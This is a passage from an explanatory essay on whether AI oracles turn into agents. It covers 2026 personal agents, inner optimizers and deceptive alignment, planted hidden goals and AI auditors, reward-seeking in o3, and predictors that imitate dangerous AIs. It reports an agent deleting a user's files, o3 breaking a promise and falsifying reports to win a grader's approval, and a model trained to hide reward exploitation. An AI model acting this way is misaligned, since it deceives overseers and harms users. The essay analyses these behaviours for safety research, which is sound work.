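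OpenAI had only sold access to a model that answered questions, and somebody else wrote the loop that turned its answers into actions. So a company can't keep its model a mere oracle just by not writing such a loop. It can watch for customers who use one and cut them off, but not once it has published the model's weights. A better oracle also improves every wrapper that can use it, since the owner may only have to change the model's name in the settings.

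### Personal agents in 2026

In July 2025 OpenAI built a loop of this kind into ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the system had its own virtual computer and asked permission before taking consequential actions. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford, who worked on the system, said that the user still started every task, but that agents should later act without being asked.

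The personal agents of late 2026 carry out tasks for their users. Meta launched one, Muse, in the United States on September 8. The company modeled it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to NDTV's *Meta rolls out Muse but not everyone is sure about privacy*. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that a user shares a goal, such as selling a car for more money, and Muse draws up a plan, fills out forms and negotiates. It keeps working after the user closes the app, remembers details the user mentioned once and makes suggestions unprompted.

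OpenAI announced its own agents, called dots, on September 29. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do alone, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Each dot has a cloud computer, and since late October some have been able to text their owners unprompted. At first OpenAI offered dots mainly to people on its expensive Pro plans because, Sam Altman explained, they needed a lot of computing power, as Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*. On December 2, after reducing their running costs, OpenAI opened them to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Dots can now sign in to websites with stored passwords and will soon have their own email addresses, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

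Both companies still require the user's approval for some actions. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something. A separate agent called Sentinel checks whatever Muse tries to do online and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives worried that people would approve actions by reflex if they had to approve every small one, so Muse can carry out low-risk tasks that the user has already authorized. A dot can pay for things only after its owner has reviewed the seller, the items and the total, and confirmed with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026).

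| | Auto-GPT, 2023 | Muse and dots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user types it | The user sets it, and the agent suggests further tasks |
| Next step | A model trained mainly for conversation | Models developed with agents in mind |
| Memory | Files and a database on the user's computer | Stored conversations, preferences and connected apps |
| Action | A program on the user's computer | A cloud computer with access to the user's accounts |
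| Approval | Every command, unless the user turns this off | Purchases and other sensitive actions |

On October 21, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse in a month and a half. About a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used it on any given day. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. According to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, internal data from around the beginning of October showed that more than 3 million people typed at least one request a week and more than 4 million used Muse in some way. Some of the difference may be people who only read or approved what Muse brought them.

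With these products, the user's goal can be much vaguer than finding three beeswax suppliers. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy and requests a refund once the owner approves. The dot found this specific goal based on the owner's general wish to save money.

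### Models trained for the loop

Auto-GPT used a model that OpenAI had trained to hold conversations. Developers now train models to work as agents. Meta says it built the model that first powered Muse for agents' work in the real world. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that an update six days before the launch improved the model's performance on such tasks. OpenAI promoted GPT-6.1 Sol as better at operating a computer.

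Such training often applies reinforcement learning to whole tasks. A developer might reward a model for booking a table on a copy of a restaurant's website. If the table is taken, the model gets no reward for giving up. It can get the reward by booking another time slot, but also by finding a way to cancel another diner's booking, unless the developer checks for that.

The model still only produces text, but its training has rewarded the effects of that text, at least in the practice environment, so it is no longer a plain predictor run by a wrapper. Part of the persistence that Auto-GPT got from its loop is now in the model's weights. Training on real use can also change those weights. Meta lets people opt out of having their interactions train its models, which implies that it may use the interactions of those who don't.

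### Gwern's argument against tools

Gwern predicted this shift from tools to agents for two reasons, the first of which is economic. People want to reach a destination more than they want advice about the route, and having a person approve each step slows the process. If an AI takes five minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes five minutes to check it, removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If a later AI prepares the decision in 30 seconds, removing the person makes it 11 times as fast, because the check now takes up nearly all the time. The pressure to remove people therefore grows as AI improves, even if people remain just as careful.

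People may also stop adding anything to the advice they act on. In advanced chess, where humans play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players won by choosing well among the moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. The humans now mostly prepare openings.

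Gwern's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. Suppose one of 1,000 successive versions of a program introduced a fault. An agent that chooses which versions to test can halve the possibilities with each test and find that version in ten tests. A tool that receives the results for ten versions picked at random would have about 170 candidates left on average. Gwern applies the same reasoning to how long a system thinks, which examples it trains on and when it consults an outside database. He adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

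According to Axios, Summer Yue of Meta described how an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac. A program that could only recommend deletions would have been less capable, but she would have kept her files.

The argument about intelligence also uses a very broad idea of action. A system that decides which version of a program to test, or which web page to read, is acting in Gwern's sense, but it need not send emails or spend anyone's money. A developer could let a model run experiments on a sealed computer and show people only the result. This would give much of the benefit Gwern describes, and the model would still work as a tool from the user's point of view. This is harder when the useful experiments are in the outside world, as in medicine or business.

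Events so far have supported the economic argument. Two of the largest AI companies released personal agents within a month of each other, and high running costs kept dots from most subscribers for only about two months. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do. He has a product to sell, but the volume of shopping gives his forecast some support. Agents are still far from replacing chatbots. Even in early 2025, when ChatGPT mostly answered questions, it had many times Muse's number of users. Many requests, such as how to phrase a condolence letter, need no action.

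Companies have not removed people entirely, even from purchases. One reason is that approval takes little time at present. If a shopping agent spends 20 minutes comparing sweaters and its owner takes ten seconds to approve one, the owner accounts for less than 1% of the time. The other reason is that even a better agent still needs its owner to confirm that they want the sweater. In chess the goal is always to win, so a human has nothing to add to a better program. Gwern expects law and the fear of disasters to slow the spread of agents, but not to remove the pressure to adopt them. That seems right for routine decisions, where owners may get tired of answering, but it is less clear for decisions that people care about making themselves.

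### Wrappers made of people

A person can also serve as the wrapper, in place of software. LawZero's three parts of agency can be divided further by separating knowledge of the situation from the ability to plan, and people often split these parts among themselves. A client tells a career coach what she wants and what her job is like, the coach suggests a plan, and she carries it out. A doctor supplies knowledge as well as planning, by running tests and prescribing a treatment that the patient takes at home.

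A company is a more extreme case. It has a goal, since it is legally expected to serve its shareholders, and it can act by signing contracts and hiring people. But it has no mind to plan with, so its board of directors plans for it, acting as a planning oracle.

Suppose a company's directors consult a language model every month. The staff give it the accounts and a summary of last month's results, it recommends what to do, the directors vote for the recommendation, and managers carry it out. This is Auto-GPT's loop with people in place of the program. The shareholders' interests supply the goal, the company's files supply the memory, and its employees take the actions. The model may have no internet access and may not be told that anyone follows its advice.

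A loop like this runs only 12 times a year, whereas a program can take thousands of steps in a day. Any director can also object. But each answer can have a much larger effect than a web search, since one recommendation might close a factory, and banks and courts will treat the board's decision as binding. The directors could stop consulting the model at any meeting, as long as somebody at the company still knew how to run the business.

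Individuals do this on a smaller scale, as when they send a chatbot's draft word for word. Gwern points out that people use Google Maps and Waze to follow the directions, so drivers become extensions of the tool and change the traffic it describes, sometimes for the worse. If 5,000 drivers each accept a shortcut down the same quiet street, they fill it with cars without any of them having decided to do so.

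The effects of a system's output can depend as much on what it is connected to as on who reads it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests in which Claude models affected real outside systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. These models were agents, and Anthropic also faulted them for discounting signs that their surroundings were real, but the same commands would have been harmless on an isolated computer. An oracle's developers face a version of this problem whenever other software reads its answers. For example, if a program automatically runs any code saved to a shared folder, an oracle whose answers are saved there can cause code to run without anyone reviewing it.

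### Goals that people can read

Despite these risks, putting a predictor inside a wrapper may be one of the safer ways to build an agent. Auto-GPT's goal was a few lines of English at the top of every prompt. Its owner could read them, change them and see the change take effect at the next step. Nobody can reliably do this with a goal that training has built into a network's weights. The wrapper also keeps a record of each step, and engineers can test or replace its parts separately. They can also send each step to a fresh copy of the model with different instructions, so that the model doesn't play the same character throughout a long task. LawZero's plan to put a predictor inside a guarded wrapper relies on a related separation.

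This case is strongest for the design of 2023. Once developers train a model for the loop, the written goal may be only part of what guides it. Suppose someone tells an agent to get at least $8,000 for a used car and to be honest with buyers. If training rewarded the model for completed sales, it may not mention the faulty gearbox unless a buyer asks. The owner would see this habit only by reading the messages, not the instruction. Muse keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, so an owner could find the omission there, but people use an agent largely to avoid that kind of reading.

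The separation does make such habits easier to test for. An engineer can keep the model and change the written goal, for instance by telling the agent that the sale doesn't matter as long as the buyer knows about every fault. If the agent still leaves out the gearbox, the problem is probably in the model, and rewriting the goal is unlikely to fix it.

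## A text predictor that acquires its own goal

If an agent keeps a bad habit after its owner rewrites the instructions, the habit probably came from training. That is unsurprising, since developers reward agents for finishing tasks. Some researchers think a model trained only to predict text could also acquire a goal that nobody gave it, though that would be much stranger.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard argument. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that lower the error. The trained model may be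 more like the bottle cap and only apply habits that work well, but it could also run a search of its own, and would then contain an inner optimizer.

### Five steps to a hidden goal

The argument has five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Training selects models with low prediction error | Shown |
| Searching internally can lower the error | Shown for some tasks, plausible for text |
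| The search ranks its options by some objective | True by definition, but the objective may change with each question |
| The objective may concern the outside world | Conjecture |
| The model predicts well only while this serves the objective | Conjecture |

The second step depends on the task. A few rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, but chess has so many positions that the strongest programs search for a move each time. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple formula to show when training would favor search. They measure effort in bits, where each bit halves the range of behaviors still under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend on *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a different response. Giving the model the ability to search with *x* bits of effort costs *f*(*x*), and the rest goes into tuning its habits. Each situation then receives

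(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits and each bit of search ability takes 20 of them. Search alone then gives every situation 50 bits, however many kinds there are, because the model can use its whole search ability each time. Tuning alone divides the 1,000 bits among the kinds of situation, so each gets 100 bits if there are ten kinds but only 10 bits if there are 100. Text describes a very wide variety of situations, so on this reasoning a text predictor is a good candidate for internal search.

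A preference for simple models also favors search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to store than every turn of one long maze. But a limit on computing time favors habits that work without search. Training also improves a model by small changes, so it may not produce a search procedure if a partial one doesn't help. Hubinger and colleagues called the conditions for inner optimizers "very poorly understood" and said that the systems of 2019 certainly did not contain dangerous ones.

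The third step can be harmless. A model predicting the next word of a letter might compare several words by how likely the writer is to use them. Likelihood is then its objective, but only for the present word. The argument requires an objective that stays the same across many questions. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search tends to produce such an objective, but they say it is unclear whether this is true.

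For the fourth step, they imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to find doors or to find red things. Both goals earn the same reward until someone puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, where an agent that learned to find red things might skillfully navigate to a chair. The example shows how an agent can finish training with the wrong goal. It explains less about how a text predictor would come to have a goal in the outside world, because its training never gives it anything to reach there.

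The fifth step is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Suppose a model's objective is to maximize the amount of printed paper in the world. If it predicted badly during training, the training software would change its weights, and it might lose that objective. A model that took this into account would predict well until training ended, leaving a perfect training record, and then favor answers that led people to print more. For this to happen, its objective would have to extend beyond the current question, and the model would have to know how training works and recognize when it was over.

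### Simulated beings inside an ideal predictor

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, described a stranger route in 2016. Cohen and Hutter restate his argument in eight steps, then reject it, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. The argument is easiest to follow for an idealized predictor that no real computer could run. This predictor considers every possible program, discards those that don't match the data it has seen, and combines the forecasts of the rest. Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, so the shortest programs count most.

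Some of these programs would simulate whole universes, and a few of those universes might contain intelligent beings. The beings might suspect that a predictor was simulating them and want to influence the world it served. They could broadcast data chosen partly at random, hoping to match the predictor's data. If they succeeded, the predictor would rate their broadcast as a good explanation of its data. The beings could then insert a well-timed mistake, such as instructions for building an AI that served their interests. The goal would belong to the beings inside one of the predictor's hypotheses, and the predictor would only be fitting hypotheses to its data.

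This could happen only if such beings found the scheme worthwhile and the program containing them were short enough. Suppose an honest description of the data takes 1,000 bits. If the program with the beings takes 990, it has about 1,000 times as much weight as the honest description. If it takes 1,050, the honest description has about a million billion times as much weight, and the beings have practically no influence.

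Christiano thought the beings' program might be shorter because a direct description of the data has to give the laws of physics and also say where in the universe the data comes from. Specifying the location takes many bits, which the beings' program might avoid. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings need the same information, since they have to imitate data from the right place. If the beings choose which world to imitate from a list of important worlds, the predictor can use that list directly and leave out the beings. A defender could answer that a program might need the beings to work out which worlds are important. Cohen and Hutter doubt this, and point out that if the explanation involving the beings were simpler, people should also accept it for everything they have ever seen.

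According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thought it possible but unlikely that the argument is correct for the advanced AI people will actually build. Real neural networks do not work through a list of all programs, and nobody knows how closely their training resembles this ideal. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect hostile simulated beings in a language model. It is more useful for showing that a predictor with a harmless aim can still pass on the output of a goal-directed process it uses as an explanation.

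### A goal confined to the computation

Cohen and Hutter also argue against inner optimizers in general. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model trained to imitate people would be doing a terrible job if it took control. Training pushes such a model toward being indistinguishable from a human, and they argue that anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain in detail how that training would fail.

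One such explanation is Yudkowsky's argument that hard prediction requires a goal to direct the search, and that more resources would help with almost any goal. Suppose, then, that a model does contain an inner optimizer, which decides what the model should pay attention to in order to predict accurately. Cohen and Hutter argue that it still would not try to influence the world:

1. To choose between actions, the inner optimizer needs some account of what each action leads to.
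2. If two accounts fit its past experience equally well, it is unlikely to take the much more complicated one seriously.
3. On a narrow account, its actions affect only the computation that produces the present prediction. On a wide account, they also affect the computer, the people who read the output and everything those people do.
4. During training, its actions have never had a visible effect outside the computation before the computation ended. Anything that happens afterwards is irrelevant to its goal.
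5. The narrow account therefore fits all its experience and is simpler, so the inner optimizer will not treat the outside world as something it can change.

Suppose the model has to predict the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story. Its inner optimizer might choose whether to reconsider the butler's alibi or the gardener's. Choosing well requires a good deal of knowledge about alibis, but not about what will happen when a name appears on somebody's screen.

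Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide account is more complicated, even if a good predictor must already understand the Earth in detail, including the computer it runs on. The inner optimizer has to compare actions, including ones it will never take, but a description of the Earth covers only what the computer actually does. To choose between actions, the inner optimizer would also need a rule for how each possible action would change the state of one particular computer. The laws of physics do not supply this rule, so the wide account has to add it.

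Another objection is that a computation might affect the world before it finishes, for instance if an unusual pattern of activity disturbed the hardware. Engineers design computers to prevent such disturbances, so one is unlikely to happen by accident. An inner optimizer might cause one on purpose, but only if it already treated the outside world as something it could affect.

The argument resembles Cohen's earlier design for an agent in a sealed room, which penalized theories that needed a lot of memory to model the outside world. An ordinary text predictor has no such penalty, so the argument depends on whether training favors the simpler account.

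Hubinger and colleagues suggest another way for a predictor to acquire a goal. Predicting people may require something like human judgment, complete with motives, and a model that can reason about other people's plans might reuse that ability for plans of its own. Cohen and Hutter reply that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict what a factory owner will write next, a model may have to work out which suppliers the owner should email. That calculation doesn't send any emails. (A model that writes as a character with dangerous goals is a separate problem, because its output may then contain the plan.)

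### Whether training would remove a hidden goal

Cohen and Hutter argue that even if a hidden goal arose, and the model imitated people during training only to protect it, further training would gradually remove the goal. Some part of the network must predict what a human would write. The part with the hidden goal only approves that prediction every time, and a fixed "yes" would do this equally well. Training could lower the error by using those weights for something else, such as recognizing unusual cases. The part with the hidden goal could not prevent this by choosing its outputs carefully, because during training its only safe choice is to approve.

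Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about reinforcement learning. A model that seeks approval for the sake of a long-term goal needs extra reasoning to check whether approval still serves that goal. If training never requires this reasoning, the model may lose it and simply seek approval for its own sake.

Cohen and Hutter admit that this is "not a knockdown argument". Training can't repurpose weights so easily if they both imitate people and serve the hidden goal. They still expect the goal to fade, just as a network trained to recognize both pictures and music would get worse at music if its developers trained it only on pictures from then on. That seems likely over a long training run, but nobody has shown how quickly it would happen, and a goal that arose near the end of the run might survive.

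### What a capable model could work out

The weakest part of Cohen and Hutter's case is its reliance on past experience. Someone who has never pulled a fire alarm still knows what pulling one would do, because they have read about alarms or seen others use them. Similarly, a language model's training text contains many descriptions of how companies train language models and what people do with the answers. A model that reasoned well could apply these descriptions to itself. It might recognize that a passage looks like a user's question and infer that someone will read whatever comes next.

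In such a model, the narrow account might no longer be simpler. If the inner optimizer used one general method to work out the consequences of everyone else's actions, it would need a special exception to ignore the consequences of its own.

Cohen and Hutter reply that having knowledge of the world is different from treating it as something to act on. A model needs information about language models to predict articles about them. But when it predicts a fixed text, considering how readers would react to its answer does not make the prediction more accurate, so training does not reward it. Their argument about what training rewards is convincing, but behavior that training does not reward could still appear as a side effect of general reasoning ability.

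A model that understood its situation would still need a reason to use that knowledge. If its inner optimizer aimed only to predict the present text, it would have no use for printed paper or political power. The reply therefore makes the fifth step of Hubinger's argument more believable but does little to support the fourth. LawZero makes a stronger claim in defense of predictors, that few accurate predictors are dangerous.

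### Planning ahead without a lasting goal

Researchers can look for internal search directly. In 2025, a team at Anthropic traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model's representation of "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line. It then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

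This is good evidence that a language model can choose an end point and write toward it, even though it produces one word at a time. It supports the second step of the argument, but this "goal" concerns only the text and lasts for one line. Haiku had also been through more than prediction training, so we can't tell from the experiment which kind of training produced the planning. Prediction training alone could plausibly have done so, because thinking about how a line will end helps in guessing the next word of a rhyming poem.

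Planning can also emerge in systems that don't process text. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained simple neural networks to find food and survive in a simulated landscape. The networks learned to explore systematically, remember where food was and plan future movements, although nobody had built a planner into them. The researchers could detect this only with methods borrowed from neuroscience. Unlike a text predictor in training, these networks learned by reinforcement, and their actions changed what happened to them next.

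### Goals that researchers planted

Other researchers have put hidden goals into models on purpose, to see whether anyone could find them. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents about invented flaws in the systems that score models' answers. One invented flaw was that recipes scored higher if they included chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit flaws that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which could not examine the weights or the training data, did not.

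Companies now use AI auditors for some of this work. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other models whose system prompts contained hidden behaviors. Their first two reward schemes failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Results improved when a judge compared pairs of investigations and some of the investigated models had no hidden behavior. The small auditor then scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and seldom raised false alarms. Rosu and Wang also cite a test in which the auditing systems companies use largely failed against models trained to resist detection.

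These experiments show that a neural network can hold a hidden goal and that investigators can sometimes find it. They can't show how often such goals arise on their own, because the researchers put them there. Finding a goal in a text predictor might also be harder. Marks's model was already exploiting the scoring system when the teams examined it, whereas a model that was waiting for training to end would have shown no bad behavior for them to notice.

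### Models that learned to please the grader

The best evidence of a goal that nobody deliberately trained into a model comes from reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied whether such training teaches models to pursue a grader's approval instead of what their users or developers want. This is hard to test because a model with either goal behaves the same way as long as the grader rewards the right behavior. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader prefers doesn't work well, since the model may not believe it or may recognize that it is being tested.

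The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded single quotation marks in code and users who preferred double ones. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. If both copies then wrote code in the style their own grader supposedly rewarded, they were following the grader and not the users.

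Højmark and colleagues first tried this on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of the four tests. The researchers blame that version's training, partly because the original model already favored the grader, but the result calls for some caution about the method.

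They then applied it to four stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later stages followed the grader more strongly, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents instead described a conflict between two of those others, the results changed little from stage to stage, which makes it less likely that later stages were just better at absorbing documents. The increase in following the grader was clear in two of the four main tests but smaller and less certain in the other two.

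A further experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

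At the late stage, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model could succeed only by falsifying a report. Models trained to cheat on programming tests also responded more to the grader. In a test of coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. The increase was smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

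A small replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too brief or too narrow to produce reward-seeking, or the effect may depend on details of how OpenAI trained o3. One positive result from a frontier company's model and one negative result from an open model are too few to show how common the effect is.

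### Why reinforcement might favor reward-seeking

A trait can spread during reinforcement learning even if it isn't directly rewarded. Suppose a model begins 10% of its attempts at coding tasks by working out what the grader will check. Those attempts score 0.8 on average, and the others score 0.6. If each round of training multiplies the share of each approach in proportion to its score, the first approach's share rises to about 13% after one round and passes 50% after eight.

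*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Traits that didn't affect the reward became more common if they tended to accompany good answers and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones. A similar equation works on a larger scale in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The developers fitted one constant to a single training run, then used the equation to forecast how much rewards would improve across 318 runs. The correlation between forecast and result was 0.79. The equation also predicted, from measurements taken before training, whether particular kinds of misbehavior would grow or shrink under different rewards.

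Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one of these pressures. If a developer divides 1,000 training steps equally among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets 100 steps of reinforcement. Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and doing that, can help with all ten, so it may get 1,000. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simplified mathematical model where sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

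More varied training usually corrects a wrong goal. For example, an agent that has learned to approach red things will stop if its developers add blue doors to the training mazes. Varied training may not correct reward-seeking, because a model that works out what each new grader rewards will keep scoring well.

### Why this leaves pure predictors undecided

In reinforcement learning, a model's output can influence the grader's judgment, so learning about the grader can raise the model's score in ways unrelated to the task. A text predictor, by contrast, is scored only on how accurately it predicts the next word. A model that first worked out how its developers would score it, and then predicted the word, would do no better than one that just predicted the word. Training would therefore not favor reward-seeking, and would tend to remove it if the extra reasoning used up capacity that the model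 needed for prediction.

The o3 results are therefore weak evidence about a model that has only predicted text, but they matter a great deal for commercial chatbots, most of which go through reinforcement learning after they are trained to predict text. Even in those models, seeking a grader's approval is different from wanting power over the world. Højmark and colleagues' test can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. They warn that in an extreme case a reward-seeker might try to take control of the reward process, but none of their experiments gave a model the chance to do so.

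A more direct test would start with a model that had finished prediction training and received no reinforcement. Researchers could train two copies on documents that gave opposite accounts of what a certain kind of answer would lead to, such as the developers keeping the model or deleting it. They could then check whether the copies assigned different probabilities to the same ordinary sentences on unrelated subjects. A consistent difference would suggest that the expected consequences were influencing the predictions. If there were no difference, the model might still have a goal unrelated to the consequences described in the documents.

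## A text predictor that imitates a dangerous AI

A text predictor with no goal of its own can still write as if it had one. If a dangerous AI probably wrote the first half of a document, the most accurate prediction of the second half is whatever that AI would write next. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat this as a major danger of using language models as oracles. They still think carefully prompted predictors are the safest known way to get AI to do work as good as a human's or slightly better.

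### A brilliant paper from the future

A text predictor in effect continues its prompt as if the prompt came from a real document, so small changes in wording can matter a lot. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title of a paper that claimed to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The model continued with an essay saying that no single solution existed. When they added that the paper was a technical report from ARC, a research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution.

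Someone might ask a more capable model for a brilliant alignment paper dated several years ahead, hoping to get the research early. To predict the text, the model has to estimate who would have written it, and it might assign a high probability to an AI author. Similarly, an exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer.

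Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI systems write 100 of every 1,000 alignment papers in that future year. Half of the AI papers reach the required quality, compared with 1% of the papers by people. That gives 50 brilliant papers by AI and nine by people, so about 85% of the brilliant papers come from an AI:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85.

Asking for a better paper can make this worse. If only one in 1,000 human papers is good enough and the AI figure stays the same, the share rises to 98%.

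Most of these AI authors might be harmless. But if one in five wanted to manipulate its readers, about 17% of the brilliant papers would come from manipulative AIs, and an honest predictor would imitate such an AI equally often when it generates a brilliant paper. A hostile AI might also publish a paper designed to mislead anyone who asked a predictor about the future.

A predictor can imitate a dangerous AI if it can represent the possibility that one exists, even if the predictor isn't superintelligent and has never seen text by such an AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who is trying hard to do what a malicious superintelligence would do, and whose advice nobody should trust. The predictor's own ability probably limits the imitation, just as an amateur who imitates a chess champion still plays like an amateur. A weak predictor would use weaker tricks, and reviewers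 would have a better chance of noticing them.

It is unclear whether language models predict the future when asked to. GPT-3.5 often classified news articles dated after 2022 as fake, but it classified one about snow in New York dated July as real. Hubinger and colleagues' best guess was that models of the time mostly predicted a present-day document that claimed to be from the future. If so, future AIs would be less of a concern, but a full solution to alignment would be so surprising today that its most likely author might still be a hidden AI.

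### Where the remedies stop working

The prompt could describe a world in which AI authors are rare. It might include news reports that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or that a nuclear war has set back civilization but spared some safety researchers. If these details cut the share of papers written by AIs from 10% to 0.1%, only about 5% of the brilliant papers would come from an AI.

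However, a prompt can supply only evidence, such as news reports, which a superintelligent AI could fake. Suppose the predictor assigns a one in 1,000 chance that such an AI already exists and has faked the reports, and a one in 10,000 chance that the war and the brilliant paper are both genuine. The hidden AI is then ten times as likely an explanation, and adding more unlikely events to the prompt makes it even more likely. This calculation assumes that the AI would fake these particular reports, which Hubinger and colleagues think it could do if it knew what people were going to ask.

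They also consider several other remedies:

| Remedy | Why it might help | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on older text | A powerful AI was less likely to exist then | The model lacks newer knowledge |
| Describe a world that builds AI safely | An AI author is more likely to be trustworthy | Someone already has to know a safe method |
| Ask the model how to prompt it | People could plausibly have answered this question | The answer may itself imitate an AI |
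| Remove AI-written text from the training data | The model may learn never to predict an AI author | The filter may miss some, and an AI could get people to write for it |
| Accept only machine-checked proofs | A false proof fails the check | Few useful answers take this form |
| Split the work into many short projects | Nobody has long to build a dangerous AI | Each project is another chance to imitate one |

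People also can't safely use the results of one short project in the next, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI.

The simplest remedy is to ask for less demanding work. If AI writes 10% of all papers, and 60% of AI papers and 30% of human papers are acceptable, only about 18% of the acceptable papers come from an AI. Asking for work beyond the model's ability raises the risk without improving the answer. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful prompting can safely produce any work that a group of humans could conceivably have done. For anything beyond that, the predictor would almost certainly imitate an AI, so people would need another method.

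### A forecaster inside the prediction

Self-fulfilling predictions can return even if a model has no information about itself, because the world it describes may contain other forecasters. Suppose a model writes next month's news by drafting a story and revising whatever it rates as implausible. Its training text mentions a forecaster that is nearly always right and whose forecasts depositors follow. The model rates a draft in which this forecaster is wrong as implausible, so it changes the forecast or the events until they agree. In the earlier bank-run example, the final story might have a 10% forecast and a calm month, or a 90% forecast and a run.

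If the famous forecaster is the model itself, under a name it doesn't recognize as its own, the model's answer will be a fixed point. Keeping a model ignorant of itself therefore doesn't rule out self-fulfilling answers. The loop isn't inevitable, because a model that writes strictly from beginning to end can't go back and change the forecast, although it will tend to make the later events match it.

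A prompt could, like the counterfactual oracle, describe a world in which a random draw has erased the model's answer. Hubinger and colleagues point out that other AIs in that world might still predict what the answer would have been and act on it. The model might also treat it as more likely that an AI had tampered with the draw than that it came out this way by chance. They conclude that the prompt probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI, which is harder than excluding only the dangerous ones.

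### Stories about AI in the training text

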